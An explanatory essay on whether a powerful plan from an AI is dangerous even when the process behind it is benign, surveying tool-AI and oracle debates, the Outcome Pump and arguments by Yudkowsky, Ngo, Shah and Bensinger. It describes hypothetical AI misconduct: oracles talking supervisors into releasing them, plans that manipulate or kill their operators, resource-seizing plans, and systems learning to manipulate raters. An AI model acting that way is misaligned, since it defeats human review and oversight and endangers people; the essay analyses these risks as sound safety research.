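# Whether a powerful plan is dangerous even when the process that produced it was harmless

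## What does it mean to say that the plan is dangerous and not the planner?

Most work in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious damage, concerns the system itself: what goals it has, whether it deceives the people who run it, and whether they can switch it off. Some researchers argue that much of the danger lies in the plans that the most capable systems produce. They think a plan able to transform the world is dangerous whoever or whatever wrote it, because the features that make it work also tend to make it destructive. Other researchers reply that how a plan is produced determines much of its content, and that people who read a plan before acting on it can catch more problems than the first group assumes. The disagreement goes back to at least 2012. It bears on whether people can safely use a very capable AI as an adviser, taking its plans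 while giving it no power to act.

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (Wentworth, 2020) describes an imaginary case in which someone asks a future text-predicting AI to design a cheap, simple fusion generator, small enough to build in a garage and strong enough to power a house. The person builds the generator, finds that it works, and shares the design online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. The person never thought to ask about that, and the system would have answered truthfully but had no reason to bring it up. Once the design is in wide use, other people eventually work out how to make the bomb, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home, with no way to take the information back.

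A commenter under the post objected that a design is only one of the things a bomb-builder needs. A truck driver once built a replica of the Hiroshima bomb as a hobby, using public sources, but home-made nuclear bombs have not become common because a builder also has to obtain the materials and hide them. Wentworth's story assumes those obstacles away, which is fair in a thought experiment, but how dangerous a plan is depends partly on what it takes to carry it out.

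### The terms

A *plan* is a description of steps that would bring about a stated result if someone carried them out. It may be text, a design or a program, so the drawings for the generator count. The *planner* is whatever produces the plan, whether a person, a program, a group or a mindless search. *Search* means considering possible plans and keeping those that score well by some measure, as a route-finding program does when it compares routes by distance and traffic. The *reviewer* is the person or group who decides whether to carry out the plan. In Wentworth's story, the reviewer is the person who asked the question, and they check only whether the generator works.

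An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions and leaves all action to people, while an *agent* chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. However, Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines agency by the kind of planning a system does, so under that definition a system that can only answer questions may still be an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal for an AI trained to have no goals of its own, concedes that an oracle affects the world through the people who use its answers. An oracle that maximised the accuracy of its predictions over the long run could do better by giving answers that made the world more predictable. Even an oracle that is only trying to be correct can change what it predicts, much as a forecast of a bank run can start one.

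A *convergent step* is one that helps with almost any goal, such as getting more money, getting more computers or making sure nobody can interfere. Convergent steps are the main reason to expect ambitious plans in general to be harmful. The generator design contains no convergent steps, and its danger comes from the physics of the device. The story is therefore an example of a harmless planner producing a harmful plan, but it isn't evidence that ambitious plans are generally harmful.

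### What "harmless" can mean

Someone who calls a process harmless, or *benign*, may mean that no part of it intends harm, that someone approved every step, or that the person who supplied the goal really wanted it. A process can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Wentworth's system has no goals of its own, and an honest observer would have approved of each stage, from the question to the design to the working machine. The problem is in the goal the person gave it. They asked for cheap power, but they wanted cheap power in a world where people can't build warheads in a garage. Wentworth attributes this to two ordinary human limits. People do not fully know what they want, and they cannot think through all the consequences of a large change, so they sometimes get what they thought they wanted and find that they do not want it.

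A process can include steps that people would not approve of even when its intention and goal are good. A team looking for a vaccine may mean no harm and want exactly what the public wants, yet skip the control group to save time. Intention can also be the only thing wrong. Suppose an engineer with a grudge joins a bridge project hoping to wreck it, but finds that colleagues check everything and so hands in only sound work. The town gets the bridge it wanted through steps that anyone would approve, even though the engineer meant harm throughout. We therefore can't tell whether a plan is good just from whether the process that produced it was good.

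Here, a process for producing a plan is *benign* if no part of it aims at harm and an honest observer would approve each step. The definition doesn't require the goal to be right, because a person can give a benign process the wrong goal.

Another comment on Wentworth's post shows that a harmless process may guarantee little about the safety of its plans. Suppose the system imitates human writers, and 99 in 100 people able to invent garage fusion would notice that the design could be used to make a bomb and keep quiet, while the other one would publish it. If someone asks the system for a text that begins "To make a fusion reactor", it will imitate the careless inventor, because the careful ones never wrote such a text. The resulting plan is dangerous even though no part of the process aims at harm.

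### Tool AI and oracles in 2012

The question arose from an argument about whether advice is safer than action. On 11 May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The institute's researchers worked on how to give a superintelligent AI a goal that humans could live with. One of the post's objections was that the institute had overlooked a simpler kind of machine, which Karnofsky called tool AI.

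The proposal compares two programs, an agent and a tool. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action. The tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the best action, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also scored well. The model for the tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that such a program has no reason to trick anyone, and that describing it as wanting something is a category error. If more data would improve the tool's results, its output can include that fact and how to collect the data.

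The safeguard here is the human who reads the answer. That person sees the program's reasoning and predictions, has no reason to fear deliberate deception, and can run tests before doing anything large. Karnofsky thought tools were dangerous but much safer than agents, because complex plans usually fail when no feedback corrects them along the way. The same post also includes a reason not to trust human approval too much. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% once the institute's AI was running, even if the institute had a formal argument that the AI's goal was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. This was partly because a team can implement its values correctly and find that the values themselves are catastrophic in some way nobody foresaw. Wentworth's questioner makes the same kind of mistake with a tool.

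Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied later that year. Much of the reply concerned the step in which the program explains itself, which is easy to describe in English but hard to build. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planning program offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as promised. One could require that plans be understandable, but then the program is choosing its words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from another participant in the discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky admitted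 that he had not got far in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software has this difficulty all the time. Google Maps does not think as its users do, but its display serves them well enough. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and its predictions would be hard for anyone to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to inspect it. They did not pursue the matter further, and neither had a way to measure how much a reviewer can understand of a plan that no person could have written.

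Because it is difficult to give a superintelligent system safe goals in general, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considered a narrower option, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and discussed methods of controlling it. Karnofsky, who had seen the paper before its journal publication, objected that its oracle was an agent trapped in a box, with a drive of its own, whereas a tool has no drive to contain.

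Oracle researchers saw the human reader as a weak point as well as a safeguard. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, observed that even a perfectly boxed oracle might escape through its answers, because a skilled enough one might persuade its controllers to give it more control. In informal role-playing experiments, people playing the oracle had talked their supervisors into releasing them surprisingly often. Armstrong and O'Rorke responded with restricted designs, such as an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. These worries assume a planner with motives, but Yudkowsky made a broader point in a 2021 conversation with Ngo. Responding to a suggestion about purely intellectual problems, he said that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world".

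In Wentworth's story, a human uses an AI that has no motives of its own. Wentworth compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe if and only if the operator uses it safely. A saw's dangers are obvious, but a very capable AI is valuable for problems too complicated for people, where they don't know what to be afraid of. A commenter objected that nobody had claimed tools were harmless, only that a tool does not work against its users, which removes one class of risk. That seems right, and Wentworth's case does not refute it. Wentworth replied that the problem is one of design. If two identical levers sit side by side in a cockpit, some pilot will pull the wrong one, and any danger left for users to avoid likewise carries a chance of an accident with every use. The commenter thought people might take that chance less and less often, since accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned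 how accidents happen. That is reassuring only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from.

### Three claims that travel together

By 2023 some writers had moved the danger out of the planner altogether. Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, called it a misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of something murky about agents or self-awareness. The danger, on this view, belongs to any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard enough to reach. People who argue along these lines often run together three claims:

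(a) powerful plans are usually harmful;

(b) a reviewer cannot tell a harmful plan from a good one by reading it;

(c) making the planner safe therefore does not help.

The questions that follow test them one by one, since each can be true or false without settling the others.

Bensinger asserts a version of (a), that "the vast majority" of plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal are dangerous. Much depends on which goals count. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Raemon (2022), *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about asking an oracle to cure cancer, proposed swapping the cancer cure for other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster through founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it plainly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to grant it for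 the galaxy, so someone has to explain what makes the tasks in between dangerous. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Raemon raises claim (b) in the same dialogue by imagining an optimistic researcher who intends to inspect the oracle's plans and discard the unfriendly ones. Raemon doubts that the researcher can tell which plans are unfriendly, and also questions how many the researcher would have to read before reaching a good one. Suppose 99 plans in 100 are harmful and the reviewer always spots them. The reviewer will read 100 on average to find one worth using, which is tedious but safe. Now suppose only one in 100 is harmful, but the reviewer can never spot it. Someone who acts on 100 plans then has about a 63% chance of carrying out at least one harmful one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). So plans can be dangerous if (b) is true, even where (a) is false. The fusion story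 does not support (b) in its strong form, because one question to the system would have exposed the bomb. The reviewer could have found out but did not know to ask, which is a different failing from being unable to detect the harm, and perhaps one that is easier to fix.

Claim (c) does not follow from (a) and (b). Suppose 1,000 plans would all reach some goal, 990 of them harmful and 10 good, and a reviewer cannot tell them apart. A planner that picks at random delivers a harmful plan 99% of the time. Now suppose the planner works in a way that excludes 99.9% of the harmful plans and none of the good ones. About one harmful plan remains alongside the ten good ones, and the risk falls to roughly 9%. Most of the possible plans are still harmful and the reviewer still cannot tell them apart, so (a) and (b) both hold. But the planner's safety has reduced the risk, so (c) is false, even though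 a 9% chance of disaster is still far too high for most purposes.

So (c) follows only with the further premise that nothing about how the planner works changes the mix of plans it produces. Bensinger does argue that current methods are on track to yield something closer to randomly sampled plans than to the plans of very able humans. But Bensinger also describes a remedy, machinery that draws from a much narrower set of plans that are still powerful but far less dangerous, which is a way of making the planner safe. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply supports the same conclusion. A route-finder does not examine every route, so its answer depends on its search shortcuts as well as its goal, and the same would hold for any planner facing a problem too large to search completely.

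Researchers are still trying to build planners of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that may use outside tools, such as databases and simulations, only to answer the current question more accurately. Its training must not teach it to steer the world through its use of those tools. Work like this would be wasted if (c) were true. If (c) is false, researchers still need to find out how much such restrictions change the contents of a plan, and whether the plans they allow are still powerful enough to be worth asking for.

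## Why would a plan be dangerous if nothing that made it meant harm?

Whether restricting the planner helps depends on how its plans become dangerous. Yudkowsky's explanation starts with an imaginary machine that has no mind, the Outcome Pump, which he described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in November 2007, five years before the exchange with Karnofsky. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified result occurs. If someone connects it to a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, the coin lands heads, because the device undoes any history in which it lands tails.

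### The burning building

The user can also give different results different chances of a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, a 99% chance for heads and a 1% chance for tails make a fair coin land tails 99 times in 100. If a result would ordinarily happen with probability p, and the Pump resets it with probability r, its final probability is proportional to p × (1 − r). That gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for tails, a ratio of 1 to 99. Someone who wants as much of something as possible, without knowing how much is possible, can let r fall as the amount rises. But if the result is too unlikely, the Pump's time machine breaks down before it can happen.

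In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, their elderly mother is inside, and nobody is near enough to hear a shout. The Pump does not understand English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, lets the software pick out the body attached to them, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump almost always resets time if the user presses its emergency Regret Button, but as the user reaches for it, a falling, burning beam kills them.

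The mother dies because the user specified distance but not her survival. The user's death is odder, since nobody specified anything about the user. But the device removes histories in which someone presses the button, leaving only those in which the user is satisfied or cannot reach the button. Killing the person who might interfere is a convergent step, and here a machine with no concept of a person produces it.

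Yudkowsky gives no odds for the fire, but invented ones can show what determines the result. Suppose that without the Pump the mother has about a 90% chance of staying inside, a 10% chance that someone carries her to the street, 20 metres from the centre, and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Suppose also that 1 − r doubles each time her distance from the centre grows by a fixed number of metres, which the user can set.

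| 1 − r doubles every | She stays inside | Someone carries her out | The explosion throws her clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0.003% |
| 6 metres | 44.7% | 50.1% | 5.2% |
| 4 metres | 2.4% | 8.5% | 89.1% |
| 1 metre | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The device, the goal and the building are the same in every row. At the gentlest setting, the Pump usually leaves her where she was. A stronger setting raises the chance of rescue to about 50%, and no setting raises it much above 51%. Beyond that point, any extra strength makes the explosion more likely. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a search narrows the possibilities, measured in bits. Choosing one possibility in a thousand takes about ten bits, and each doubling of the number of possibilities adds one more. The explosion starts out 100,000 times less likely than the rescue, so it needs nearly 17 bits in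 its favour to become equally likely.

Forbidding the explosion does not make the wish safe. When the user in the story adds a rule against scattering the building's materials, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new rule records one judgement that the user made by imagining a result and seeing that it was bad, and there are too many such judgements to write down. The user wants the mother alive, but also unburned and not terrified. They would let the family dog die to save her but would not sacrifice another person, though they might hesitate if that person were a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe if it contains less than the whole of human morality, except when the genie is not very powerful or intelligent, which is the case in the top row of the table.

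The same post describes a real case. Some biologists had argued that if selection favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to breed less. When experimenters imposed this selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of young females. The biologists didn't foresee this because they considered only solutions they would have used themselves. Yudkowsky thinks requests sound safer than they are for the same reason. A person who agrees to fetch somebody's mother from a fire never considers blowing up the building, so neither person notices that the request allows it.

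In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the post is not about AI and does not argue that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand what people value. It concerns how much a system's own goals would need to include. A language model can easily tell the user that an explosion is not what they meant, but a search may not use that knowledge when it ranks plans.

The Pump also differs from an adviser because it acts at once, without review. If it had printed "an explosion will throw her 100 metres" and waited for approval, anyone would have refused. So the story explains how a mindless search can find a horrible way to reach a goal, but Yudkowsky needed an argument about written plans to show that people would then carry it out.

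### From a time machine to a written plan

Yudkowsky told Ngo in the 2021 conversation that this argument had come to him while he was writing an unpublished story about time travel in a universe that has to stay consistent. In the story, the time loop killed the people who built the machine, though nothing wanted them dead, because if they had lived they would not have let the traveller go back, or would not have kept the loop open for so long. Yudkowsky already had human intelligence and evolution as examples of processes that reach unlikely results, and this third example made him see that such a process need not involve a mind.

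Yudkowsky later asked people to think of a paperclip-maximising AI as a faulty time machine that outputs whatever leads to more paperclips. If building tiny machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is true whether or not anybody has built a paperclip maximiser, and a strong enough search will find that plan. He placed the danger in the search "being strong and effective at all", rather than in the details of how it works.

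Ngo asked why a strong search could not have blind spots or built-in prohibitions. Yudkowsky answered that even a superintelligent AI would be weaker than a time machine, which can in effect pick winning lottery tickets. But he said it would not overlook a strategy that people can see, so it would find at least the ways of getting paperclips that people can work out. This does not rule out prohibitions, because a system can see a strategy and still have been built to reject it. Yudkowsky himself doubted that he had answered Ngo's question.

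So Ngo asked instead why training should produce strong general searchers at all. Developers train most current AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers little by little to improve its score. Yudkowsky said that the answer depends on how intensive the training is, and that many systems trained this way are far from superintelligent. But a difficult problem contains many smaller problems, and he expected training to find one general way of solving them before it found a separate solution for each. This prediction about AI development could be wrong even if everything he said about paperclips is right.

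Ngo then proposed an adviser, a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system selects the plans people see and why this would be safer. If a superintelligence designs molecular machines, he saw no obvious difference between its sending DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and a person retyping them into an email. He is right if the person only retypes them. A reviewer who can reject a plan adds safety only to the extent that they understand it. Review would give nearly complete protection in the gas main case and almost none against a long string of DNA letters.

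Ngo also suggested that a planner might produce plans the way the visual part of the brain recognises objects, without steering towards any result. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who moderated the conversation, summarised the point as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". In these debates, *consequentialist* describes anything that selects actions for their results, and a plan is a path to a result, whoever or whatever wrote it.

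It is hard to dispute that plans are aimed at results, but this is equally true of a recipe for soup, so it cannot be what makes a plan dangerous. Soares was concerned more specifically with plans that would force events into a narrow range of outcomes, such as a plan for a start-up that would succeed almost every time, partly through superhumanly good analysis of its competitors' psychology and weak points. He called such plans scary regardless of their source. But he also wrote that one can learn very little about a plan's target from its strength, and that this is where the worry comes from. A reviewer who knows only that a plan is powerful should be unsure of its target, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the target is bad.

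### A planner that never acts

Ngo tried to separate two things that Yudkowsky had linked, reasoning about how to bring about results and trying to bring them about. He described a system that would do only the first. It would receive a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and return a plan that would reach the goal from there. Yudkowsky agreed that someone could in principle build such a planner and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous".

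He doubted that training would produce a planner that cared only about hypothetical problems. Natural selection favoured reproduction but produced human beings, who care about many other things, and training on hypothetical problems might similarly produce a system that cares about more than those problems. He also pointed out that a plan which would kill or mentally corrupt its operators in an imagined situation might do the same to the real people reading it. And someone could describe the actual world to the planner, which would then produce plans for real life without any change inside it.

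Soares expected some readers to object that the planner still only describes actions, while a dangerous agent carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference, but said that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing, meaning that a very short program could execute whatever the planner writes. In a later short story, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a person believes they have made a safe system, a text predictor with carefully placed gaps in its abilities. It responds to a request about paperclips with a program for the user to run. The user reads and understands the program, and sees no need to assume a hidden motive. The model only had to recognise that present-day models can write simple programs that carry out the ideas on a list.

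In both cases, no one reviews the plan before it is carried out. If one added line of code would make a planner act on its plans, much of the safety depends on nobody adding that line, and an impatient user or a competitor might well add it. That is a good reason to be careful about who has access to such a planner, but it isn't evidence about what the plans contain. If the plans were good, the extra line would produce an agent that did good things.

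### How hard the plan was to find

Ngo then distinguished the part of a plan that tells people how to carry it out from a part that may manipulate them into doing something they would otherwise refuse. He thought the manipulative part might stay small if training restricted a system to short, high-level descriptions. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good. Ngo replied that he didn't think the parts were separable either, but that one could be much larger than the other in some cases.

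Yudkowsky's more serious reply was that the length of the plan does not matter. He could write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", and this very high-level plan would be perfectly safe because it took no work to find. If a short plan would save the world, someone has to explain why people have not already thought of it and carried it out. Perhaps the missing idea was hard to find. The system would then have had to understand many complicated things about the world and steer through them accurately, and a small error in where it was steering could be very dangerous. If the idea was not hard to find, he said, the plan would not work.

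However, a plan can be hard to find without being harmful. Finding a safe's six-digit code may take a million attempts, about twenty bits of selection, and the result is just a number that opens the safe. The owner cares only whether the code works, so testing it on the safe leaves out nothing the owner cares about. In the burning building example, the measure was distance but the user cared about much more, so a stronger search did more damage. More selection is dangerous when the measure leaves out something that matters to the user. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this in the same conversation, saying that if a machine-readable proof of a theorem could save the world, he would turn to that at once.

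Ngo conceded that for extremely advanced systems, people may have to reason from the task alone, because they can say so little about how the system does it. But he was asking about systems only somewhat beyond human ability, and whether training could tilt them so that they spent 99% of their time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. For the system to be safe, he said, that share would have to be so small that it never finished the thought.

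The total time spent thinking about how to kill people matters more than the percentage. If a design takes the equivalent of 1,000 years of human engineering, 1% is ten years, which is enough time to plan a murder. If it takes a month, 1% is an hour or two. Ngo's proposal is therefore more promising for the modest systems he had in mind than for the ones Yudkowsky was describing. The purpose of the thinking also matters, because a careful engineer spends a lot of time working out how a bridge might kill people so that it doesn't.

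*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which Ngo wrote after the conversation, begins by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Yudkowsky had already agreed that machines could beat humans at many tasks without being able even to try to take over the world. He also thought it possible that a system could design molecular machines from a huge stock of shallow patterns, without learning enough to understand that people were involved, though he regarded this as a miracle that nobody should count on. When Ngo asked how such design differs from predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did, Yudkowsky said the question might be decisive. If the two tasks called for the same kind of thinking, a later version of AlphaFold could perhaps do both just as safely.

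### The argument in steps

The whole argument is roughly as follows. The label after each premise shows whether it is about the world in general or how people build AI.

1. For many goals, some of the most effective routes include steps that people would hate, such as killing whoever might interfere. (The world.)
2. A search that keeps the best-scoring plans will keep a harmful plan if that plan scores best, unless the score takes the harm into account. (The world.)
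3. The stronger the search, the more likely it is to reach routes that nobody thought to forbid. (The world.)
4. It takes a strong search to find a way to results that people cannot achieve unaided. (The world.)
5. The measures that people know how to give an AI leave out much of what they care about. (How people build AI.)
6. The first systems able to search this strongly will be general ones, as good at finding routes through people as through molecules. (How people build AI.)
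7. Someone who carries out a plan without understanding it brings about the same result as a machine that carries it out. (The world.)
8. Therefore a plan for a result beyond human reach can do great harm even though no part of the process that produced it aimed at harm.

The premises about search and about blind execution (2, 3 and 7) are close to truisms. How often the best routes are hateful ones (1) depends on the goal, and a lucky or simple idea sometimes achieves a great deal without much search (4). Yudkowsky's pessimism depends mostly on the two premises about building AI, and he did not present them as true of every possible system or method. When Ngo summarized him as claiming that an AI able to do these difficult tasks "will need to" search in a very general way, Yudkowsky objected that "very very little is universally necessary". He was talking about the systems developers are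 likely to build first. He made the same correction when Ngo attributed to him the view that no training method could achieve the 99-to-1 split. He had meant the methods people would come up with in the three months to two years before somebody else destroyed the world. Those are claims about planners and the people who make them, so even on his account the way a planner works can change how dangerous its plans are.

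### Shah's objections

In November 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drafted a summary of the debate for a newsletter and asked both men to check it. His discussion with Yudkowsky that followed is the closest examination of the claim that the plan itself is dangerous. In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky replied that systems that state plans without carrying them out might be an improvement, but not a big one. If such a system planned for a goal that nobody meant, and people did not understand the plan, the draft continued, the plan could still cause extinction, even if no "agent" wanted the goal.

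Yudkowsky thought this gave the proposal too much credit. He wrote that having people carry out the plans is not a significant improvement if the plans are supposed to be powerful enough in human hands to save the world. If the plans were too weak to have any inhumanly large effects, the AI would be about as useful as a rock. He found the remark about there being no agent confused and said he would never put it that way. Shah's draft also said that Yudkowsky considered it plausible, though unlikely, that a narrow AI could do better safety research than humans. Yudkowsky replied that it was not plausible, because the work would be powerful enough to make such a system dangerous. He asked Shah not to call any of this his main argument, since he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah had also written that catastrophe follows "unless" people find a way to constrain the goals of plans.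 Yudkowsky wanted the draft to say instead that catastrophe is expected by default, because he did not want to rule out other solutions.

Shah agreed that plans with a very large impact require reasoning about consequences and that such reasoning is frightening. But he thought that measures like having people carry out the plan raise the level of intelligence at which disaster occurs, because a written plan can kill everyone only if it is complicated enough that the people carrying it out do not realise where it is leading. Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal act* for an action large enough to stop others from building a catastrophic AI. If human review means that a system needs more ability to lead people into disaster unnoticed than to plan a pivotal act, there is a range of ability in which a planner is both useful and fairly safe. Shah thought there was a reasonable chance of this. Yudkowsky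 thought that any system strong enough to help would already be past the point of danger, and neither had a way to measure how much ability is needed for a pivotal act or for disaster.

Shah's other objection was that planning is frightening only if it is aimed at a bad goal. He asked Yudkowsky whether either of them, if much more intelligent, would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and let the aliens correct it along the way. Soares said he could but would not be motivated to. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer about a fictional species that eats its babies. He said he could help them on their own terms, but wouldn't want to unless someone paid him enough. Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. Soares largely agreed. He said the problem would be mostly solved if there were a powerful system that only produced plans for reaching a given goal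 while leaving people able to correct course, and that the hard part is aiming the system in the first place.

Shah then decided that he had misread Yudkowsky. He had taken "the plan itself is dangerous" to mean that any plan capable of building molecular machines is dangerous whoever wrote it, which he thought was obviously false if the planner had good motives. He now took it to mean that reading the plan adds no safety, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would choose a plan that convinced its readers. Yudkowsky neither accepted nor rejected this interpretation in his next messages. This claim is much easier to defend, but it makes the planner the source of the danger again.

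The Outcome Pump does not fit either reading well, because it has no motives and still kills two people. Shah's point holds if "badly motivated" covers any search that ranks plans by the wrong measure, but then the point has little to do with intention. Every step of a process can be benign even if the process ranks plans by the wrong measure, such as distance from a building.

The remaining question is why the measure would be wrong. Yudkowsky argued that a game-playing AI acting in the real world would remove people for the same reason that it stomps on a Goomba, one of the walking enemies in *Super Mario Bros.*: it has a goal and they are in the way. Shah agreed that this would happen if the goal was bad. But he complained that when he asked where the bad goal came from, the answers he kept getting were circular, because they described what a capable system would do once it had one. In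 February 2022 Yudkowsky returned to the transcript with two answers. The first was that training tends to produce aims that match the intended one in the situations used for training but diverge from it elsewhere, as happened when natural selection produced humans. The second was that the people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic mistakes, so a system that learned exactly what earns a high rating would learn that it can get one by manipulating them.

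Those answers are about how developers train AI, so no one could learn them by studying plans, but they are not circular. Without them, the argument proves that harmless intentions don't guarantee a harmless plan. The breeding experiments are enough to establish this, because the selection that ended in cannibalism had no intentions. The argument does not prove that a powerful plan is probably harmful. In the burning building example, the chance of the explosion ranged from 0.003% to near certainty depending on how hard the Pump selected, but it would have stayed low at every setting if the user had been able to specify a safe rescue instead of distance. To show that a powerful plan is probably harmful, one would also have to know how many of the plans that reach a given goal are harmful, and whether the planner is more likely to produce the harmless ones.

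## Are most plans that would reach a very ambitious goal harmful?

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues that most plans that would reach a very ambitious goal are harmful. The example goal is to build fast whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain that thinks as the original does but runs faster. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that anyone could write in some existing formal language, such as a programming language, with shorter plans more likely to come up. If all anyone knew about the plan was that it would achieve this goal, Bensinger expects that pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone.

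Bensinger gives three reasons. First, fast emulation is so hard that achieving it will usually involve gaining a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes convergent steps, such as controlling as many resources as possible and eliminating potential threats. Third, people are both resources and threats, because their bodies, food, water and air are materials with other uses, and they might build a rival AI with a different plan.

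Some invented numbers show how convergent steps could come to dominate the plans that work. Suppose there are ten million candidate plans, and one in ten seizes resources from people. Each plan that seizes resources has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and each of the others has a 1 in a million chance. About 1,000 of the million plans that seize resources will then work, along with about nine of the other nine million. So 99% of the working plans seize resources, although only 10% of the candidates did. If seizing resources made no difference to success, the figure would stay at 10%. The argument therefore holds only if harming people makes a plan much more likely to succeed, and how much more likely varies from goal to goal.

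A commenter on the post thought a hunter-gatherer might have reasoned the same way about airlines or the microchip industry, concluding that nobody could organise so much research and labour without enslaving much of society and killing whoever got in the way. Bensinger replied that people are safe in this respect because they have human values, and that they could build emulations with good results in many different ways. Bensinger fears powerful optimisation towards a measure that leaves those values out. He therefore accepts that harmless routes to the goal exist, and shifts the argument from the number of harmful plans to the way a planner ranks them.

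### A list of cures for cancer

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which Raemon paraphrased from a real conversation, Wentworth makes a similar argument about an oracle. Someone asks it to cure cancer, and Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most possible plans do nothing, most of those that work acquire resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to people. A few words can describe a plan that takes whatever helps, but human values need a very long description, so few plans on the list will happen to respect them. He suspects that many people instead picture the oracle writing 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable. His argument is meant to apply to the list itself, before any agent has chosen from it.

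*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that shows what a plan near the top of the list might contain. In it, an AI that has to cure cancer as fast as possible thinks of millions of untested compounds and gives every living person several tumours so that it can test all the compounds at once.

However, a plan can respect human values without describing them, as a recipe for a drug that kills only tumour cells does. One commenter on the dialogue argued that the form of the oracle's answer also matters. A chemical mixture to inject into patients could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure, but it would need an enormous number of parts that work together. Ordinary drugs are far simpler, so they probably make up much more of the list, and the typical bad answer is a drug that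 kills the patient along with the cancer. By contrast, a program run on a server has to gain a good deal of influence before it can treat anybody, and seizing more is then a much smaller step. So the same goal can have mostly harmless or mostly harmful solutions, depending on what kind of answer people ask for.

A draw that favours short plans will also favour plans that hand the work to a new AI. Another commenter observed that "build a powerful problem-solver and give it the problem" is a short plan, even though the full list of steps the problem-solver would take might be very long. That may be a good reason to fear short plans, but it hardly applies to a planner that has to write out its steps.

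### From possible plans to the plan someone gets

Nobody will draw a plan at random, so the plans actually produced may differ from most possible plans. Most pages that people write make sense, even though most possible arrangements of letters are gibberish. Bensinger accepts in a footnote that neither a random draw nor a civilisation of brilliant humans is a good approximation of how machine learning works today. The footnote adds that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and that neither will stay true of AI.

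The more strongly the planner favours harmless plans, the less its output reflects the proportions in the list. Suppose that one working plan in 1,000 is harmless, and that the planner is 100,000 times as likely to produce any given harmless plan as any given harmful one. If each of the 999 harmful plans has a weight of 1, the harmless one has a weight of 100,000, so the chance that the planner produces it is 100,000 ÷ 100,999, or about 99%. The other rows below use the same calculation.

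| Harmless share of working plans | How strongly the planner favours each harmless plan | Harmless share of its output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | not at all | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 100,000 to 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion to 1 | 99% |

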